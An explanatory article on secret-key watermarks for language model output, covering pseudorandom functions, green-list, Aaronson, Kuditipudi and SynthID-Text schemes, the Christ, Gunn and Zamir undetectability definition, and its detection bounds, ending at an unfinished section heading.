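# Secret-key-only detection of language model watermarks and its cryptographic guarantees

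## What does it mean to need a secret key to detect a watermark?

A language model watermark is a statistical signal that the model's operator places in text during generation so that a program can later recognise the text as that model's output. The signal lies in the choice of words, and the text reads as ordinary prose. The operator usually uses a secret key, a string of random bits, both to place the signal and to detect it. For some schemes, the inventors have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody without the key can detect the signal in any feasible amount of computing time.

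Operators have other ways to recognise machine text. A classifier can look for differences between machine and human prose, but these fade as models improve. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues report in *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier for low accuracy. An operator could also store every response in a database and search it on request. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then designing a watermark at OpenAI, objected in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that such a search could reveal how other people had been using the model. It also would not reliably distinguish text that only the model would have produced from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

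### Where the room for a signal comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

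Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the model assigns probability 0.5 to "hot", 0.3 to "cold" and 0.2 to "delicious". The software can choose the next word by picking a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "hot" if the number is below 0.5, "cold" if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and "delicious" if it is above 0.8. Running the same prompt again produces a different number, and possibly a different word.

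The user never sees that number, so it can carry a watermark. Lecture slides from UC San Diego illustrate this with a biased coin. Someone draws a hidden number uniformly between 0 and 1 and reports heads whenever it falls below 0.7. Anyone who sees only the reports sees a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but anyone who also sees the hidden numbers knows how each toss will be reported. Similarly, an operator who can reproduce the hidden numbers behind a text can check whether its words agree with them more often than chance would predict. A person who wrote "hot" without the model would agree with the hidden number only by chance.

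Aaronson described the simplest case, in which the model gives several tokens equal probability. The software computes a secret score for each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. The choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can add up the scores over a long passage and find that the total is abnormally high. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson stressed that such a scheme does not make the text worse, because it leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the software uses them.

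If the next token has probability 1, every hidden number leads to the same word, so that token can't carry any of the watermark. This problem may grow as models improve. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note that the next token tends to be less random in larger or more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can reduce the randomness further.

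### Three algorithms and what they should achieve

The standard definition comes from Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Setup takes a security parameter λ, a number that fixes how hard the scheme should be to break, and produces a secret key.
- Wat takes the key and a prompt, and generates a marked response.
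- Detect takes the key and a text, and answers true or false.

Detect does not take the prompt as an input. A detector that needed the prompt would be of little use to a teacher who has only a suspicious essay. Detect also does not have to run the language model, so checking takes little compute. Zhao and colleagues allow the generating key and the detecting key to differ, though the two keys are the same in many schemes.

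Soundness means that text written independently of the key is almost never flagged. The probability of a false flag is taken over the random choice of key for any fixed text, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how people write. Zhao and colleagues regard this as essential, because a false-positive rate that held only for certain kinds of text could lead to disproportionate accusations against people who write other kinds. Soundness does not cover text that depends on the key, such as a paragraph pasted from a watermarked chatbot or a forgery by an attacker who has studied watermarked text.

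Completeness means that the detector almost always flags unedited watermarked text, provided that enough randomness went into generating it. *Lecture 7*, from MIT course notes by Mantri and Wang (2026), shows why this condition is needed, using a question with one correct answer that a person and the model would both write word for word. Flagging the answer would falsely accuse the person and break soundness, while letting it pass would miss the model's output. Designers accept the miss because a false accusation does more harm.

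Robustness is a stronger requirement than completeness, because the detector should still flag watermarked text after someone has edited it. The term means little unless one specifies which edits are allowed, and how many. No scheme can withstand every edit, since an editor could replace the whole response with unrelated human-written text, which a sound detector must not flag.

### A keyed function that looks like coin flips

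The operator needs hidden numbers that look random to everyone else but that the operator can recompute months later from the text alone. A cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom function (PRF) generates these numbers.

Imagine a function that takes a key and a phrase and returns a number between 0 and 1. Under the operator's key, the phrase "the soup was" always gives 0.12. The phrase "the soup is" gives 0.87, which has no visible relation to the first result, and under a different key both numbers change. Anyone with the key can immediately compute the number for any phrase, but to someone without it the outputs look like independent random draws, and knowing a thousand of them doesn't help in guessing the next.

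The exact definition sets up a test. A distinguisher, here an algorithm that tries to tell a keyed function from a random one, faces a sealed box. The box contains either the function F with a randomly chosen key k, or a truly random function R, which amounts to an endless table of coin flips. The distinguisher feeds in whatever inputs it likes, studies the outputs, and finally answers 0 or 1. F is pseudorandom if every efficient distinguisher D behaves almost identically in the two cases:

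|Pr[D answers 1 when the box holds F] − Pr[D answers 1 when the box holds R]| ≤ negl(λ)

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. The term on the right is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. MIT's *Symmetric Encryption* (2026), a set of staff notes, describes it as "practically never". If the gap is 2^−λ and λ is 128, the gap is about 3 in 10^39. Mantri and Wang add that the key must then be at least λ bits long, because an attacker could guess a shorter key with probability greater than 2^−λ.

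A 128-bit key can stand in for a vast table of random values. *Lecture 6* (Kalai, 2025) presents the classic construction, due to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. It uses a generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. For each bit of the input, the function runs the generator on its current 128-bit string, starting with the key, and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. The string that remains after 128 steps is the function's value for that input. There are 2^128 possible inputs, but computing the value for any one of them takes only 128 steps.

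Cryptographers widely assume that pseudorandom functions (PRFs) exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. Web browsers use a function of this type, ChaCha20, to encrypt traffic. A PRF lets the operator of a watermark use a short key. Without one, the operator would have to store a fresh secret number for every token (Gao and Wang, 2026, *Lecture 8*, MIT notes).

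A PRF alone does not make a good watermark. Mantri and Wang describe a deliberately naive scheme that generates a response, applies the keyed function to the whole response, and appends the result as a tag. Detect recomputes the tag and compares the two. The scheme is sound, since a made-up tag has at most a 2^−λ chance of matching. It is also complete, even for answers with no randomness in them. But it has no robustness, because a user can easily delete the tag.

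### How much randomness a text contains

Completeness promises detection only where there was enough randomness, so the promise needs a unit. Christ and colleagues use empirical entropy. For a text x that the model might write in response to a given prompt,

empirical entropy of x = −log₂ Pr[the model responds with x]

and the unit is the bit. Take a text of ten tokens, each of which had probability one half when the software drew it. The probability of the whole text is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and −log₂(1/1,024) is 10. The text carries 10 bits, as many as ten fair coin tosses.

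Because probabilities multiply along a text, their logarithms add, so we can count bits token by token. A token of probability 1/8 contributes 3 bits, and a token of probability 1 contributes none. Ten tokens of probability 0.99 contribute about 0.15 bits in total, and reaching the 10 bits of the first example would take roughly 690 such tokens. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a watermark will be detectable, since a page of boilerplate may contain less usable randomness than two sentences of fiction.

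The measure must apply to the particular text, not to an average over everything the model might have written. Gao and Wang explain why with a model that gives one fixed answer half the time and a random 1,000-bit string the other half. Its average entropy is 501 bits, but the fixed answer has only one bit. A sound detector cannot flag that answer, and a watermarked model that produced it noticeably less often could be distinguished from the original. So half of all responses go unmarked despite the high average.

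The detection guarantee is stated in terms of a text's empirical entropy, which only someone with the model and the prompt can compute. The detector generally has neither, so it usually cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a given text. A "false" result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since the watermarked model may have produced it when it had little choice of words.

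### Three claims in one phrase

When somebody says of a watermark that only the owner can detect it, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest meaning is that running the official detector requires the key. SynthID-Text, the watermark Google DeepMind developed and put into its Gemini models, works this way. According to Dathathri and colleagues, its scoring function takes a text and the watermarking key and returns a measure of the evidence that the text is watermarked. Google has published the code, but outsiders still cannot test Gemini's text because they lack Gemini's key. Requiring a key to run the detector does not by itself hide the watermark, though. In the naive scheme, anybody can see the appended tag, even though only the key holder can verify it. Subtler marks may be noticeable too. If a scheme favours certain words strongly enough, a patient observer can detect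 the preference without running the detector.

A much stronger claim is that no one without the key can efficiently detect the watermark. This cryptographic property is called undetectability, and Christ and colleagues define it by formally comparing the watermarked model with the original. It covers every test that an outsider could run in feasible time, including tests that no one has invented yet. The claim is limited to efficient tests because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key. The key must also be secret, because anyone who could run the detector could use it to tell marked text from unmarked. Christ and colleagues observe that an operator may still choose to publish the key. Doing so ends undetectability, but the text stays as good as before by any standard of quality that does not depend on the key.

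The remaining claim is that only the owner is permitted to run the detector on a text and see the result. This is company policy, which can change at any time without any change to the mathematics. Aaronson complained in his later talk that people have to apply to Google for its detection tool and that the company has been "stingy" with access, which leaves out many of the teachers who have asked him for help. In a reply on its developer forum, Google wrote that it had no public or self-service tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models, and that its open-source text detector works only for people who run a model themselves and manage their own keys. Many arrangements are possible between a closed detector and an open one. Zhao and colleagues ask how many texts an outsider may submit, and whether the detector returns only a yes or no or a detailed score.

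These claims do not always hold together in practice. A company could keep its key secret and run a free web page that checks any text a visitor pastes in. The detector would still need the key, but anyone could use the detector. The page would not contradict a proof of undetectability, because the definition by Christ and colleagues lets the outsider query the two models as often as time allows but gives no access to a detector.

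The three claims don't cover how hard the mark is to remove. As Zhao and colleagues point out, an attacker can strip a watermark without learning the key.

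## How do keyed watermarks mark text?

Every keyed watermark combines a source of hidden numbers with a rule that uses those numbers to choose a token. *MARKMYWORDS*, a watermark benchmark by Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), separates the source from the rule in published designs and shows that most of these parts are interchangeable. Three of the four designs below, which date from 2022 to 2024, compute the hidden numbers from the last few tokens of the text with a keyed function. The fourth, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, reads them from a long secret list.

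### Green lists

The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) splits the vocabulary anew before every token. In the private version, the software applies a PRF to the previous few tokens and uses the result to shuffle the vocabulary. A fixed share of the tokens, γ, goes on a "green" list and the rest go on a "red" list. The simplest variant allows only green tokens, which works badly when the text needs a red one, for example if "Obama" is red after "Barack".

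The practical variant merely favours green tokens. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies that token's probability by e^δ before the software rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example, "The soup was" continues with "hot" (0.5), "cold" (0.3) or "delicious" (0.2). Suppose that "hot" is red, the other two are green, and δ is 2, so that e^δ is about 7.4. The probability of "hot" falls to 0.12, while "cold" rises to 0.53 and "delicious" to 0.35. When the model is nearly certain, adding δ has little effect. For example, the probability of a red "Obama" falls only from 0.999 to about 0.993.

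To check a text, the detector recomputes the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above the count expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

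"A Watermark for Large Language Models" reports a test of the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, which continued news articles for about 200 tokens. With δ at 2 and half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4% of roughly 500 marked passages and flagged no unmarked ones. Most of the missed passages had little randomness. In one, the model reproduced a sports report almost word for word, and the passage scored −1.13.

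The formula assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, which is false when a phrase recurs. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", every "Barack Obama" adds another green token, and the detector could flag a human-written article about him as watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated phrase only once.

The key hides which tokens are green, but not the change in probabilities. An outsider who sends the soup prompt a few hundred times will see "hot" about 12% of the time. If the outsider also has the unmarked model, the difference from its 50% is obvious. Without that model, the outsider can change a preceding word that should hardly matter and see the probabilities change sharply.

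Mapping all the lists is harder than noticing that they exist. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that it takes |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the list. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens when h is 1 and about 10^14 when h is 2. A larger h hides the lists better but makes the mark more fragile, because changing one token scrambles the lists for the next h positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3 for the basic scheme. They also propose choosing at random from more than eleven keys for each response, with every word green under half of the keys, so that the preferences cancel out over many responses.

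### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson explained only the case of equally likely tokens. The general rule came in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token i, a PRF takes the candidate together with the tokens just before it and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. Aaronson was using windows of five tokens, counting the candidate. If the model gives the candidate probability p_i, the software writes the token with the largest value of

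r_i^(1/p_i)

In the soup example, suppose that the function returns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6^2 = 0.36 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9^3.33 ≈ 0.70 |
| delicious | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003 |

The software writes "cold". An unlikely token has a large exponent, which shrinks its value, so the software picks it only when its r is close to 1.

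The rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. We can show this by treating the r's as uniform random numbers, which is how they look to anyone without the key. The value r_i^(1/p_i) then falls below x with probability x^(p_i), so its density at x is p_i·x^(p_i − 1). Token i wins with the value x if all the other values fall below x, which happens with probability x^(1 − p_i) because the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p_i. Multiplying the density by this probability gives p_i at every x between 0 and 1, so token i wins with total probability p_i.

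The detector can recompute the r of every token in the text without the p's. Winning tokens tend to have a high r. Aaronson's score adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the text. On average, an unmarked token contributes 1, while a marked token contributes 1.5 if its probability was 0.5, about 2.3 if its probability was 0.2, and 1 if its probability was 1.

A marked text of 200 tokens, each an even choice between two words, has an expected score of 300. Unmarked text of that length would score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the two are easy to separate. If only 20 of the 200 tokens were even choices and the rest were certain, the marked text's expected score would be 210, which unmarked text could easily reach by chance.

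Aaronson proved a general version of this, which he described on AXRP. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token and with the logarithm of the confidence required. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text needed, while cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

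An outsider can learn nothing from a single token chosen this way without breaking the PRF. But the rule is deterministic once the key and the context are fixed, so the same prompt under the same key always produces the same response, as Piet and colleagues point out. A user who asks twice for a short story and gets the same story word for word will notice the repetition, even without knowing what caused it. Piet and colleagues restore some variety by skipping the watermark at randomly chosen tokens, which also weakens the signal.

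### A long secret sequence

Recomputing the hidden numbers from recent words can also bias the text within a single response. If the same few words recur, so do the hidden numbers, which push the text towards the same continuation. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found that this bias was clearly noticeable for prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Their design instead takes the hidden numbers from a long random sequence that the operator shares with the detector. Each token uses the next entry in the sequence, whatever the words are.

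One version of the design also has a secret ordering of the vocabulary. Suppose the order is "delicious", "hot", "cold". The software picks tokens by interval, as in ordinary sampling, but lays out the intervals in the secret order, so that "delicious" covers 0 to 0.2, "hot" covers 0.2 to 0.7 and "cold" covers 0.7 to 1. If the next entry in the sequence is 0.85, the software writes "cold". High numbers tend to go with tokens late in the secret order, and the detector can look for that correlation without knowing the probabilities. Another version takes the r's for Aaronson's rule from the sequence, and it did better in their experiments.

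The detector doesn't know which part of the sequence produced a text, so it tries every position and keeps the best match. It then repeats the search with new random sequences. If the true sequence matches better than all of 999 random ones, the text gets a p-value of 0.001, meaning unmarked text would match this well only once in a thousand times.

With the Aaronson version, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B from 35 tokens, at a p-value of 0.01 or less. On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, they detected only about a quarter of the responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, because the answers contained less randomness. Their proofs guarantee little for texts this short. If the version with the secret ordering uses a sequence of 20,000 numbers and the average token probability is one half, their upper bound on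 the p-value drops below 1 only at about 12,000 tokens. The theorem shows that detection improves exponentially with length, and they present such bounds as intuition for the experiments.

If the sequence is longer than the response, a single response has exactly the same distribution as one from the original model. Such a watermark is called distortion-free. The software starts each response at a random point in the sequence to avoid giving everyone the same answer, so two responses can use overlapping parts of the sequence and share hidden numbers.

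The expected number of overlapping pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. For T responses of m tokens each and a sequence of n numbers, it is about mT²/n. With 20,000 numbers and responses of 200 tokens, we should expect an overlap after about ten responses. To keep the chance of any overlap near 1% over a thousand responses, the operator would need about 20 billion numbers. The detector searches the whole sequence, so its running time grows in proportion to the sequence's length. The operator could instead record which numbers it has used and never reuse them, but the sequence would eventually run out.

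An outsider can't notice the watermark from a single response. But if they send the same prompt repeatedly, they will eventually hit the same starting point twice and get the same text back. For a sequence of n numbers, this takes on the order of √n attempts, which is in the low hundreds when n is 20,000.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, goes back to computing hidden numbers from recent words. A keyed function turns the last four tokens into a seed, which the software uses to compute several scores, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. It then draws candidates for the next token from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them.

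With three rounds there are eight candidates, and the same token may appear more than once. The software pairs them at random. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third rounds use the second and third scores, and the final winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running every round directly would take about a billion candidates per token, but they also give a faster way to do the calculation.

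A single round with two candidates shows why the tournament need not distort the text. Suppose the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "delicious" 0.2, and that "hot" scores 0 while the other two score 1. "Hot" can win only if both candidates are "hot", which has probability 0.25. "Cold" wins with probability 0.45 and "delicious" with 0.30. If the scores are reversed, "hot" wins with probability 0.75, "cold" with 0.15 and "delicious" with 0.10. The two sets of scores are equally likely under a random key, and averaging their results gives the model's original probabilities. The same is true for any scores and in every round, provided that each match has exactly two candidates. With more candidates the signal is stronger, but the averages no longer match the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a separate "distortionary" setting.

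The detector averages the tokens' scores over all the rounds. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Later rounds add less evidence because each round uses up some of the available randomness.

Dathathri and colleagues *mask* repeated contexts. While writing a response, the software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used. If one comes up again, the software draws the next token normally, with no watermark. This makes the whole response distortion-free, not just each token. The software can also keep the contexts from the last K responses, which extends the guarantee to K responses together. Most of the experiments used K = 1, so the software started each response with an empty list.

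Google put this single-response setting into Gemini after a live trial covering about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked responses, and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that users don't find the marked text worse, but it doesn't show that the mark is undetectable, since users were rating answers, not looking for a watermark.

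In principle, an outsider can look for contexts that recur across responses. The tournament still involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their setting makes those answers less varied.

### Later schemes and products

Many later schemes reuse parts of these designs. Piet and colleagues list nine other schemes that shift the distribution as the green lists do. One of them ignores the context, so the same tokens are green everywhere. Other schemes are distortion-free, which some researchers call "unbiased". *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) cites several of these, including DiPmark and a scheme for text with little randomness.

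Commercial use came more slowly. In late 2025, Aaronson said that OpenAI had never deployed his method, partly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor, and he called Google's watermark "extremely similar" to his. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own text watermark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes it as a response to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. Developers could opt in immediately, and OpenAI planned to start marking ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which quotes The Verge, the watermark is called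 textGrain, and Anthropic has announced a watermark based on SynthID-Text.

Google has also opened its detector to the general public since Aaronson complained about it, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). The checks that Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes for Gemini, Search and Chrome cover images, video and audio.

### One context seen twice

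The green lists change the model's probabilities. The other three designs can make a single response distortion-free, but their proofs average over a random choice of key. In practice, an operator draws one key and uses it for many responses.

Suppose an outsider sends the soup prompt twice to a model that uses Aaronson's rule. The context is the same both times, so the r's and the winner are also the same. Over a random choice of key, each answer taken alone is "hot" with the correct probability, 0.5. But the two answers always match, whereas two independent samples from the unwatermarked model would sometimes differ.

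| | Original model | Aaronson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is "hot" | 50% | 50% |
| Second answer is "hot" | 50% | 50% |
| Both are "hot" | 25% | 50% |
| The two answers agree | 38% | 100% |

If the outsider sends the prompt ten times, the original model has about a one in a thousand chance of giving the same word every time, while the watermarked model always does. The outsider can run this test without the key or any knowledge of the PRF. The test works because the software uses the same PRF output all ten times, not because the PRF has been broken.

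The leak is smaller with tournament sampling but doesn't go away. With a single round, two answers to the soup prompt agree about 43% of the time instead of 38%, and further rounds raise the figure. In the design by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the leak appears only when two responses use the same stretch of the sequence. The other two designs can leak even when the prompts differ. If different prompts lead to the same last few tokens, the hidden numbers are the same, so the next words are correlated even if the model's probabilities differ.

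Dathathri and colleagues note that researchers have used "non-distortionary" and its variants for several properties, and sort these properties by strength. The weakest covers a single token, the next a whole response, and the strongest a series of responses. Undetectability, as Christ and colleagues define it, belongs with the strongest because it has to hold over many queries.

An operator who cares only about quality may not need a watermark that is indistinguishable from the original model, and Piet and colleagues doubt that ordinary prose requires one. They tested watermarks on Llama 2, a chat model. At low temperatures, which make the output less random, green lists needed the fewest tokens for detection, with a median of about 60, and caused no perceptible loss of quality. Dathathri and colleagues later found that the distortionary setting of SynthID-Text did better than green lists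 when both reduced quality equally. The correlations do matter for secrecy, because outsiders can use them to test for a watermark, as later researchers have done with real models. Piet and colleagues also cite work in which others learned to imitate both Aaronson's and Kuditipudi's watermarks.

The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. Masking across all past responses would close the leak, but the operator would have to store every context ever used, and common phrases would soon go unmarked. A longer window makes accidental repeats rarer but lets each edit damage more of the signal. It also doesn't help against an outsider who repeats a prompt on purpose, because the first token of the answer then has the same context however long the window is. Christ and colleagues avoid this by leaving the start of each response unmarked until it contains enough fresh randomness that the same context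 will almost never recur.

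## How can the mark be hidden from anyone without the key?

### The test a hidden mark must pass

Christ and colleagues define undetectability with a test like the one for pseudorandom functions. An efficient distinguisher D sends prompts to two models. The first is always the original model. The second is either the original again or the watermarked model with a freshly drawn key. D can send as many prompts as its running time allows, repeat them, and choose each one in the light of earlier responses. Finally it answers 0 or 1. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

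|Pr[D answers 1 with (Model, Model)] − Pr[D answers 1 with (Model, Wat_sk)]| ≤ negl(λ)

where sk is the secret key and the brackets list the two models that D can query. The left-hand side is D's advantage.

An algorithm that ignores the responses and flips a coin has an advantage of 0. Aaronson's rule fails the test. If D sends the soup prompt ten times and answers 1 when the next word never changes, its advantage is about 0.999, and a longer key does not reduce it.

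Under the definition, D lacks only the key and can be designed with full knowledge of how the watermark works. Christ and colleagues remark that letting D query the original model does not make the test harder to pass, because the definition already covers algorithms with a copy of that model built in. The guarantee therefore holds against an outsider who has the complete unmarked model.

Passing the test also rules out any loss of quality that a program could measure efficiently without the key. If the watermark made a model fail a coding benchmark noticeably more often, an outsider could run the benchmark on the models with and without the watermark and tell them apart by their scores, so the watermark would not be undetectable.

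Later work has adopted the definition. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) restates it along with the definitions of soundness and empirical entropy, and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses undetectability as its standard for preserving quality.

### From tokens to bits

The construction by Christ and colleagues encodes each token as a unique string of 0s and 1s, then chooses that string one bit at a time. This takes 17 bits per token for GPT-4's vocabulary, but a code that gives common tokens shorter strings would reduce the average.

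In the soup example, suppose the code for "hot" is 0, for "cold" 10 and for "delicious" 11. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.5, the combined probability of "cold" and "delicious". If it is 1, the second bit is 1 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. "Cold" then has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as before encoding, so its empirical entropy is still about 1.7 bits. Below, p_i(1) is the model's probability that bit i is 1, given the prompt and all earlier bits.

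A secret list of random numbers, like the one in Kuditipudi and colleagues' design, is enough to hide the mark in a single response. The software writes a 1 at position i exactly when the i-th number is at most p_i(1). A PRF can replace the list, with F_sk(i) as the i-th number.

If the PRF's only input were the position, every response would use the same numbers. To avoid this, the software could also give the PRF an identifier for the response. The identifier could be a counter, but then the operator would have to keep a running count of all responses and the detector would have to try every value. It could be a long random string, but the detector would need a way to learn it. Christ and colleagues point out that writing the string into the text would be as conspicuous as appending the word "WATERMARK!". They instead use the opening of the response itself as the identifier.

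### The algorithm

The software writes each response as follows:

1. It samples bits from the model in the ordinary way, with real randomness and no watermark. After each bit, it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total.
2. When the total reaches λ, the software stops and takes everything written so far as the seed, r.
3. For each later position i, it computes F_sk(r, i) and writes 1 if the result is at most p_i(1), and 0 otherwise.

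In an example with λ = 3, which is far too small for real use, the first three bits of a response had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 when the software drew them. They contribute 1, 0.32 and 2 bits of empirical entropy, so the total passes 3 at the third bit. Those three bits become the seed r, and the watermark starts at the fourth bit. If the model gives the fourth bit a 0.7 chance of being 1, the software writes 1 when F_sk(r, 4) is 0.4, and 0 when it is 0.85.

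Aaronson's rule feeds the PRF a short window of recent tokens, which can easily recur. This scheme uses the same seed for the rest of the response but a new position for each bit, so no two bits of a response share an input. Different responses almost always have different seeds, because each seed contains at least λ bits of fresh randomness.

The length of the opening depends on the text. If every token were an even choice between two words, a 128-bit seed would take 128 tokens. Christ and colleagues' slides include an example of a 40-bit seed, from an essay on music and mathematics.

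A response that ends before the total reaches λ carries no watermark, and any undetectable scheme must leave some responses of this kind unmarked.

### The detector

The detector has the key and the text but no record of where the opening ended, so it tries the first bit as the seed, then the first two bits, then the first three, and so on. For each candidate seed, it recomputes the PRF's number u for every later position and gives the bit there a score of ln(1/v), where v = u if the bit is 1 and v = 1 − u if the bit is 0.

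In the example above, u = 0.4 produced a 1, so v is 0.4 and the score is 0.92. With u = 0.85 the software wrote a 0, so v is 0.15 and the score is 1.90. The calculation does not use the model's probability of 0.7.

In text written without the key, u has no connection to the bit. v is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and ln(1/v) averages 1. In marked text, the software writes a 1 only when u is low and a 0 only when u is high. Both cases make v small and the score large. If the model gives a 1 probability p, the average score of a marked bit is

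∫₀^p ln(1/u) du + ∫₀^(1−p) ln(1/u) du

The first integral covers the cases in which the software writes a 1 and equals p − p ln p. The second covers the 0s and equals (1 − p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). They add up to

1 + ln 2 · H(p)

where H(p) is the bit's entropy, meaning the average of its empirical entropy over the two outcomes.

| Probability of the likelier value | Entropy of the bit | Average score if marked | Average score if unmarked |
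|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The detector finds this excess only when it tries the correct seed. Any other candidate seed produces unrelated numbers, so the text scores about 1 per bit, the same as unmarked text.

These are averages, but the completeness guarantee has to hold for each particular text, so Christ and colleagues calculate the score of a given text. When the software writes a bit that had probability p, the bit's score is ln(1/p) plus a random amount with the same distribution as the score of an unmarked bit. The ln(1/p) terms add up to ln 2 times the empirical entropy of the text after the opening, so the strength of the signal is proportional to that entropy.

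The detector flags a text if, for any candidate seed, the n bits after it score more than

n + λ√n

in total. The score of n unmarked bits has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √n, so this threshold lies λ standard deviations above the mean. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set theirs at four.

Suppose λ is 10, though a real key would need a much larger λ, and a response continues for 400 bits after its seed, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The threshold is 400 + 10 × 20 = 600. The marked text should score about 677, give or take 20, so the detector will almost certainly flag it. Unmarked text should score about 400.

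### False alarms and misses

Christ and colleagues prove that text written independently of the key is falsely flagged with probability at most L · (4/5)^λ, where L is the text's length in bits. There are at most L candidate seeds, and for each one, the chance that the remaining bits pass the threshold is at most (4/5)^λ. If λ is 128 and the text has 10,000 bits (roughly 590 tokens), the bound is about four in a billion.

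The bound is also loose. In the example with λ = 10, the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. A direct calculation gives a false-flag probability of about two in 100,000.

The guarantee against misses requires much more. It applies to texts with at least

(4/ln 2) · λ√L ≈ 5.8 · λ√L

bits of empirical entropy. The opening uses up to 2λ of these bits. The rest have to lift the score past the threshold, with as much again to spare in case the random part of the score comes out low. A text that meets the requirement escapes detection with probability of about e^(−λ²/2), apart from a negligible chance that one very improbable bit upsets the calculation.

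The √L appears because random fluctuations in the score grow with the square root of the length, and the signal has to exceed them. Entropy usually grows faster than √L, so a long enough text will have enough. Christ and colleagues cite linguistic research that found a roughly constant amount of entropy per sentence or paragraph, and they measured a similar pattern in popular language models. But the text may have to be very long. At λ = 128, even a string of fair coin flips would need more than half a million bits.

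It is not known whether the entropy requirement has to grow with the length of the text. Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy, regardless of length. The software generates a whole response and applies a keyed function to it. If the result is a string of b zeros, the software delivers the response. Otherwise, it tries again. If the first response has too little entropy, the software delivers it unchanged. The detector checks for the b zeros.

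The simpler scheme is undetectable, but the software needs about 2^b attempts per response, and one unmarked text in 2^b also passes the check. With b = 10, it would generate about a thousand responses for each one it delivered and still falsely flag one unmarked text in 1,024. Halving the false-positive rate doubles the number of attempts. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an efficient and sound scheme can require an amount of entropy that doesn't depend on the response's length.

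### Detecting an excerpt

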